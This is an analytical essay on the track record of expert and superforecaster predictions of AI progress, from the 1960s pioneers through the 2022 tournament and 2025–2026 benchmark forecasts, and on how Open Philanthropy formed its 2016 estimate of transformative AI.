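An adversarial collaboration brings opponents together to work out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, after its tournament on existential risk found that superforecasters were far less worried about AI than experts were. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants in two camps. The "concerned" camp were experts in the field, and the sceptical camp were mostly superforecasters. The concerned camp's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

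The participants discussed each other's arguments and searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would be answered by 2030. Neither camp moved much towards the other. Even one of the best cruxes they found would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

Both camps gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned camp 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours calls the sceptics' long-run concern one of the most striking results. The thousand-year question covers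 a wider range of harms than the question about harm by 2100, but the answers suggest that many sceptics doubt the danger is near more than they doubt it exists.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments probably doesn't explain why the participants failed to converge, since they spent weeks on those arguments. But the institute chose them because they disagreed, so a funder's advisers may be easier to persuade. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the method's limits.

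In a 2025 pilot that addressed timing more directly, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. If developers double the computing power and their algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

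The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would put the chance at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%. Success on research tasks lasting about a day would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would settle most of this disagreement, but it would do so only if AI succeeds. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. So if both groups give AI a 40% chance of success, and success would bring their forecasts closer together, failure would have to move them further apart.

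| | Today | If AI succeeds | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 2.5 | 18.3 |

Failure would leave the groups further apart than before, and the gap averaged over the possible results would still be 12 points. (Group medians may not follow this rule exactly, but each person's own forecasts should.) More generally, two people can expect a result to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

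The same arithmetic helps explain why the 2023 collaboration found no powerful crux. Suppose a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance thinks a certain warning sign is 30% likely to appear. To be consistent, the sceptic can't expect their estimate to rise above 0.4% if the sign appears, because a 30% chance of a 0.4% risk already accounts for the full 0.12%. Only a warning sign that the sceptic considers very unlikely could change their mind by much.

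The METR participants still disagreed widely about consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took such acceleration to mean AGI, but the superforecasters were divided on whether it did. With so few participants, one or two people could have changed a median considerably. Only five of the eight experts had research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in a relevant field.

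Events may narrow disagreement more than discussion does. On the panel's ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the average gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 of a level in summer 2025 to 0.17 in spring 2026, according to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. This happened without any discussion step.

### Copied and hidden opinions

Agreement is weak evidence when people have copied one another. If one adviser estimates a 30% chance of transformative AI within ten years and two others adopt that figure out of respect, a funder who consults all three has only one independent estimate.

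Extra advisers also help less when they partly copy one another. If the errors of every pair of advisers have a correlation of r, averaging n advisers removes as much random error as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who forecast AI, but it is unlikely to be small. Open Philanthropy's three technical advisers in 2016 were close friends, and the 91% of Anthropic staff who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery work for the same company.

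Deferring can still be sensible for an individual. A biologist who knows little about AI will probably forecast better by adopting an expert's view than by guessing. But counting the biologist's answer as further support for the expert overstates the evidence. A funder can reduce this problem by asking advisers what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's forecast.

People often don't notice how much they defer to others. In Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion started by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant said that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The participant said that many rationalists, members of a community interested in reasoning and AI risk, had deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky. The participant thought that both groups underestimated how much they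 deferred, and that Open Philanthropy's influence came more from its reputation for good thinking than from its money.

The same participant, who had once worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, recalled asking an Open Philanthropy staff member what they believed about some question. The staff member refused to answer, so that grantees wouldn't shape their opinions to suit the funder. The participant found this frustrating and argued that the researchers were too opinionated to be swayed. But a funder has good reason to withhold its views if it later wants independent advice from its grantees.

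Another participant in the discussion described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. According to this participant, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection seven years later, and the hosts are unnamed.

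If the account is accurate, public statements from that period make informed people look less concerned than they were. Suppose five of ten researchers expect transformative AI by 2035, but four of those five keep quiet. Only one of the six who speak publicly would then give an early date, although half of the ten expect one. Anonymous surveys partly avoid this problem.

The person who described the 2018 talk suggested that people with confidential beliefs write them down and publish a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the author releases the text later, anyone can check that the two match. People could then test recollections like this one, but a funder couldn't use the hashes to learn what the advisers believed when it had to decide.

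## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

Several of the best-known AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s wrongly expected human-level machines within a few decades. Since 2022, most forecasters have instead underestimated progress. Neither record is a direct test of forecasts for 2050, because the early predictions came from a handful of people and the recent ones cover only a few years.

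### The early false alarms

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for Open Philanthropy and tracked down the original sources of many predictions. The histories showed one period of serious over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, rather than a repeating cycle. He was checking the argument, made by some people, that new forecasts should be discounted because AI researchers have repeatedly overhyped their field.

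Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good gave more precise dates and kept revising them.

| Year of forecast | What Good was forecasting | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | 1972 to 1989 |
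| 1962 | An explosion in machine intelligence | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | 1984 to 2004 |

In 1959, Good's central guess was 20 years away. Eleven years later it was 24 years away, although the target had also changed somewhat.

Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they look. In 1960, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article made at least one basic factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

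The earliest known survey, from 1972, also found more caution than the famous quotations suggest. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. It had not arrived by 2022, so the most cautious group was right.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow task. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when senior figures warned colleagues against raising expectations too high.

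A careful outsider could perhaps have avoided the early mistake. At a 1961 event, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted he was no expert on computers, listened to the optimists there and was not persuaded. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent under 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, might well have come to share their optimism, while someone who spent over 40 hours would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser already knew the outcome, which makes the second guess seem more plausible than it should. Still, a funder that relies on a few enthusiastic advisers is in the same position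 as the person who spent under 15 hours mostly talking to optimists.

The surviving predictions may also make early researchers look more optimistic than they were, because sceptics had less reason to publish a date. About 70% of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Long-range forecasts on other subjects are not much more instructive. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many were too vague to judge.

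### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities on 172 questions. By 2025, 38 of those questions had known outcomes, so researchers could score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had each assigned to results that AI later achieved.

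| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
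| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. One unlikely result would be weak evidence of this, since events with a 9% chance should happen 9% of the time, but four are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. All four depended on how fast language models improved, though, so a person who misjudged that one trend would have missed them all. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

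The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Over all the scored questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat the two simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*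 cautioned in 2017 that political experts had predicted worse than crude extrapolation, but suggested that AI experts might do better by using the regular trends in their field. An adviser who expects AI to depart from its trend should therefore be able to explain why.

The institute also hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. This weakens the case for giving more weight to accurate short-range forecasters, at least on distant risks. Nobody has yet run the same check on dates for AGI.

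Before 2022, forecasters showed no clear tendency to underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, a project called AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to forecast the year's progress in AI. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median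 forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
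| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench. On FrontierMath, however, many respondents had an easier task. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about two thirds of respondents answered after that, when the best score was much closer to 40%.

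Respondents' forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true one at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold from that corrected figure. The respondents who expected the fastest technical progress underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry.

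### The expert panel's forecasts, a year later

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made their first forecasts in the second half of 2025, many of them for 2030 or 2040. Several of the outcomes they predicted have already happened.

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November |
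| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, but this does not settle the panel's question, which was evidently about Tiers 1 to 3. Murphy and colleagues counted the benchmark as saturated at 90% on those tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, they run from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

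The 94% figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, does not say which tiers the figure covers. It is very probably for Tiers 1 to 3, because Todd compares it with a forecast made for the panel and gives a score of 40% for the end of 2025, close to the 40.7% in Epoch AI's results. If so, AI passed the panel's 2030 forecast about four years early.

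The problems also changed between the forecast and the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. An earlier check had flagged fatal errors in about a third. If a third of the problems had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the old version, below the panel's forecast for 2030. By the same reasoning, AI's 40% score at the end of 2025 meant it solved closer to 60% of the sound problems. Part of the jump to 94% therefore came from the corrections, and AI was already more capable in 2025 than its score suggested.

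The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which mathematicians had solved when the panel made its forecast. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a second in September 2026, through OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though validating the result could take years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The panel's question covers AI that "substantially assists" people, and five specialists in the relevant field decide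 what qualifies (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). This condition should be easy to meet, since Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 is consistent with the event happening in 2026, so its forecast for 2030 is more informative. That forecast was 20%, according to the news site Aigazine, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% even by 2040. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to first solve an unsolved problem of this kind around 2054. Todd, who expected faster progress than most panelists, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

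The programming result is weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the panel's 2030 forecast almost as soon as the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. But Todd gives a later score of 53% by the end of 2025, so the median forecast was still much too low.

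Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI could complete, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, so most of the expected increase had occurred with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track.

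### How far can anyone trust these scores?

In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

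Todd attributes the forecasts of slower progress than occurred to two mistakes. The first was to forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because the faster trend continued. The second was to expect scores to keep rising by the same number of percentage points. When a benchmark is new, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

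However, scoring forecasts before their deadlines is biased towards finding that they were too low. In October 2026, Todd could already say that a forecast for the end of the year was too low if AI had passed it, but could not yet say that one was too high. Similarly, if AI-discovered drugs or self-driving cars spread more slowly than the panel forecasts for 2030, nobody can record that as a mistake for years. The AI Digest survey does not have this problem, since all its questions were about 2025. Most of the tournament's questions don't have it either, which makes the tournament's results better evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI.

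Progress has been slower than some recent forecasts predicted. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a very fast path to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, estimates that progress on its measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small tracker, has settled five prominent predictions and counts four as misses. One miss was that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and another, from Elon Musk, was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The tracker picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so bad ones are probably overrepresented. But a funder that had believed every such claim would have cancelled slow projects that still had time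 to succeed.

### From test scores to arrival dates

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050. AI then passed 75% in 2026. How much earlier the forecaster should now expect AGI depends on why the FrontierMath forecast was wrong.

| Explanation for the early result | Revised date for AGI |
|---|---|
| This step was quick, but the rest will still take 20 years | 2046 |
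| Every step takes a fifth of the time expected | 2030 |
| The test turned out to measure less of what AGI requires | 2050 |

None of these explanations implies a later date for AGI, so the error is a reason to expect it sooner. But the forecast date might need to move a lot or not at all.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Since people with later dates forecast the same benchmark scores just as well, the accuracy of those forecasts is not enough to conclude that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The AI Futures Project suggests that conclusion, but only as a naive reading. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize.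 Lifland expected AGI around 2031 and Erdil thought it decades away, but they disagreed less about how quickly scores would rise than about what high scores would mean.

Unlike most jobs, benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and give quick, clear feedback. Employers also need time to reorganise work around a new tool. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. For a funder that cares about AI's effect on the economy, this matters as much as the test scores that forecasters got wrong. The main evidence on the other side is revenue, which depends on what customers find worth paying for and grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected.

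The panel also gave its AGI dates in spring 2026, before AI achieved its most surprising results: 94% on FrontierMath and the two Millennium Prize results. Some panelists would presumably give an earlier date today, but nobody has asked them since.

A more direct test will come in 2030. Experts in the tournament gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

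### Does accuracy survive over 25 years?

Forecasts for 2050 cover about 25 years, and hardly anyone has scored expert judgement over such a long period. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of this length in 1988 and 1997, but the last outcomes weren't known until 2022. Participants gave the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they did the same for changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* using the Brier score, for which lower is better.

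| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Share of the possible changes that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |

Extending the forecasts from five years to 25 therefore added about 0.04 to the score on nuclear weapons and 0.10 to the score on borders. Part of the increase is automatic, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which leaves more to get wrong. But the border forecasts had little skill left at 25 years. They scored about 0.15, while someone who knew only that 23% of the changes would happen, and answered 23% every time, would have scored 0.17.

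Specialists kept their advantage on nuclear weapons for the whole 25 years, so long-range expert judgement can be useful. On borders, they had no advantage at any time horizon, and accuracy fell faster. It is hard to know which subject AI resembles more. AI researchers understand the technology, as the nuclear specialists did, but the date of transformative AI also depends on investment, regulation and politics, which are as hard to foresee as border disputes.

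These results probably overstate how accurate long-range forecasts are. Tetlock and colleagues chose quantities that change slowly, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. The groups were also small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country. AI has changed much faster than the list of nuclear powers, so there is little reason to expect AI forecasters to do as well over 25 years. Averaging several people's answers improved accuracy most at 25 years, which is useful to anyone who has to rely on distant forecasts.

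The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who think an upheaval is unlikely look accurate until it happens. Someone who gave transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2026 now has a better score than someone who gave it 10%, but that is little help in deciding which of them to believe about 2036.

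## How did one funder turn its advisers' views into a priority?

When Open Philanthropy set its priorities for 2016, it could not consult anyone with a record of accurate long-range AI forecasts. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early review of the subject, had called confident forecasts "difficult or impossible" in August 2015. Nine months after that review, Karnofsky published a probability for the arrival of transformative AI.

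By then he had changed his mind about whom to ask, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016). For years, he had assumed that such an important topic must have qualified experts, and that they ignored the risks of advanced AI because they had good reasons to dismiss them. After talking to AI researchers and watching the reaction to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on those risks, he decided that most researchers had not engaged with the subject. By early 2015, he thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the funder would have to pick its own advisers. During 2015 he also changed his mind significantly about how soon transformative AI might arrive, which made the cause more appealing to him.

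### What the estimate meant

Karnofsky thought the probability of transformative AI between May 2016 and May 2036 was at least 10%, and called this view moderately robust. He called his view that the probability was at least 1% highly robust.

He used "robust" to describe how well he expected each figure to survive further research. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. For example, the 10% chance that a fair ten-sided die lands on seven is very robust, because no amount of study would change it. A 10% guess that a stranger is left-handed isn't robust, because it will jump to nearly 0% or 100% once you see which hand the stranger writes with.

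Suppose someone expects a thorough investigation to produce one of three results, with these invented chances.

| Probability of transformative AI that the investigation arrives at | Chance of that result |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 15% | 75% |

This person's own probability today is about 12%, the weighted average of the three results. They are 75% sure that the investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and 97% sure that it would support at least 1%. They regard the 1% as a floor and don't think it is the likely answer.

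Karnofsky also thought it very unlikely that his estimate would fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of investigation. About a year later, Dewey (2017), who ran the funder's AI programme, still put the chance above 10%. He gave the deadline as 2036 so that the funder would not go on saying "20 years" every year. The estimate had lasted as long as Karnofsky expected, but the funder was assessing its own figure, so this is little evidence of whether an outsider would have agreed.

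### Surveys and trends

Karnofsky covered surveys and trends first because he thought many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence. He gave much more weight to the discussions with advisers that he described afterwards.

He found Müller and Bostrom's poll of highly cited AI authors the most useful survey. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of the AI it described, and their answers had a median of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Both years fell within his 20-year window, and he thought transformative AI would mostly be easier to achieve than the AI in the survey. Taken at face value, the survey alone would have supported the 10% claim.

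Karnofsky didn't take the survey at face value, mainly because the answers seemed to be off the cuff. Respondents had apparently not broken the question into smaller ones, though he regarded doing so as normal practice for hard forecasts. The notes Open Philanthropy published with the essay quote Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters on this point. Karnofsky also listed several ways in which the survey dates might be wrong.

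| Possible problem | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|
| People who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI | Too early |
| Respondents may underestimate the difficulties in fields they don't know | Too early |
| Respondents may extend past progress without allowing for the new money and researchers entering the field | Too late |
| Respondents may not realise that another field's methods could solve the problems that look hard to them | Too late |
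| An average gives no extra weight to people working on the few methods that might turn out to be very general | Too late |

Funding and the number of researchers had grown greatly. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion, and Facebook and Baidu had opened laboratories. But Karnofsky couldn't correct the survey dates, because some errors made them too early, others made them too late, and he couldn't measure any of them. He treated the dates as weak support for a view he held for other reasons.

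Karnofsky gave even less weight to short public statements by individual researchers. One prominent researcher, Andrew Ng, had compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some forms of AI might be centuries away, but he could not find a systematic argument for that view.

The most relevant trend Karnofsky found was the falling cost of computing power, which people had used to estimate when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. A review by Muehlhauser suggested to him that this might already have happened and otherwise had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years. A computer that powerful is of little use without the right software, so the trend could not show when transformative AI would arrive. But it could have counted against an early date, and Karnofsky said he would have thought quite differently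 if such computers had clearly been several decades away.

### The list of core open problems

Open Philanthropy gave most of the weight to its long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. According to its notes, Amodei and Olah worked at the time at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford.

Much depended on whether AI would advance through many specialised discoveries or a few general ones. To do scientific research, for example, a machine would have to read papers, choose good questions and design experiments. If each of these needed its own type of algorithm, researchers would have to invent many of them, and 20 years would probably be too short. But the human brain might reuse a small set of algorithms for all of these tasks, and then a few breakthroughs could bring rapid progress on nearly everything. Karnofsky thought findings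 from neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either possibility.

Recent results from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, had made the second possibility more plausible. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard speech transcription test, the error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. Deep learning also helped a computer beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. Because one general approach had worked on such different problems, Karnofsky saw a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, would be enough for transformative AI.

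To judge how likely that was, the three advisers spent several months on a document about "core open problems", types of reasoning that people seem able to do but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. They also discussed research that might lead to solutions. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with the advisers and three other early-career researchers from universities and industry, and all six kept refining the list. The list was unpublished when Karnofsky wrote, and he left the decision to publish it to them.

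He reported what he had learned from it:

- The list wasn't clearly very long, though the group could easily have missed many problems.
- Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them.
- No problem clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the human brain.
- The combined views of the people working on the list pointed to a probability of 10% or more within 20 years.

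He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers could already name several difficult steps, some of which were bound to be slow because of long experiments and regulation.

The first three findings make early arrival conceivable, but only the fourth gives a probability. Karnofsky reported no probabilities for the individual problems, so readers can't see how the group got from the list to 10%. He also didn't say how he combined the participants' views, and if those views were far apart, the method could have changed the result a good deal.

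Failing to find an obstacle is also weaker evidence than showing that none exists. The AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s did not foresee most of the difficulties they would face, and Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed their forecasts at the time. He named only one open problem, unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. He warned that it might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically. Companies later trained large language models mostly on unlabelled text, so the group was right not to assume that this problem would cause a long delay.

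Karnofsky said he would have given a much lower figure if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower probabilities. Later dates in the surveys would also have mattered, but less. This counts in his favour, because an investigation that could only have raised the estimate would be worthless as evidence. The test would have been better if he had written down beforehand how long the list would have to be to change his mind.

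### The limits he admitted

Karnofsky knew the drawbacks of relying on three junior researchers who were also his friends. He defended the choice by saying that it let him listen to many very detailed discussions, and that theirs were the only such discussions open to him. He would have preferred to bring together leading researchers from many fields, let them debate at length and perhaps finish with a Delphi exercise. But he doubted they would give enough time, and thought arranging it might take years even if they would.

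The work needed people who knew the latest research, could make informed probability estimates, and would spend a lot of time on speculation that was unlikely to help their careers. If people who answer a short survey may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, people willing to spend months listing the obstacles to transformative AI probably are too. He mentioned this bias when he discounted the surveys but not when he explained his trust in the advisers.

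Karnofsky's essay on "hits-based giving", also from 2016, gives Open Philanthropy's general reasons for accepting advice from friends. If a few very successful grants account for most of the good a funder does, refusing ideas from the people whose judgement it values most could make it miss some of its best opportunities. The essay recommends telling decision-makers about personal connections, looking hard for opposing arguments and consulting staff without those connections. This is a reasonable case for making risky grants on a friend's advice, but it gives no reason to think the friend's probabilities are accurate.

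The funder also looked for outside criticism. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion essay on the case for funding, Karnofsky reports that it asked 35 AI researchers without close ties to it for a conversation, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. About three quarters of the conversations were with senior researchers or tenure-track academics. The funder tried especially hard to reach sceptics and found fewer strong ones than it expected, but a few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the risks. On timing, Karnofsky concluded from conversations with researchers in the field only that his view did not seem clearly unreasonable, which most of them could probably also have said of a 3% or a 30% estimate.

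### Was this a bet on a tiny probability?

In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger offers an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to pay, they can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. Critics say some arguments for working on AI risk have the same form because they multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives.

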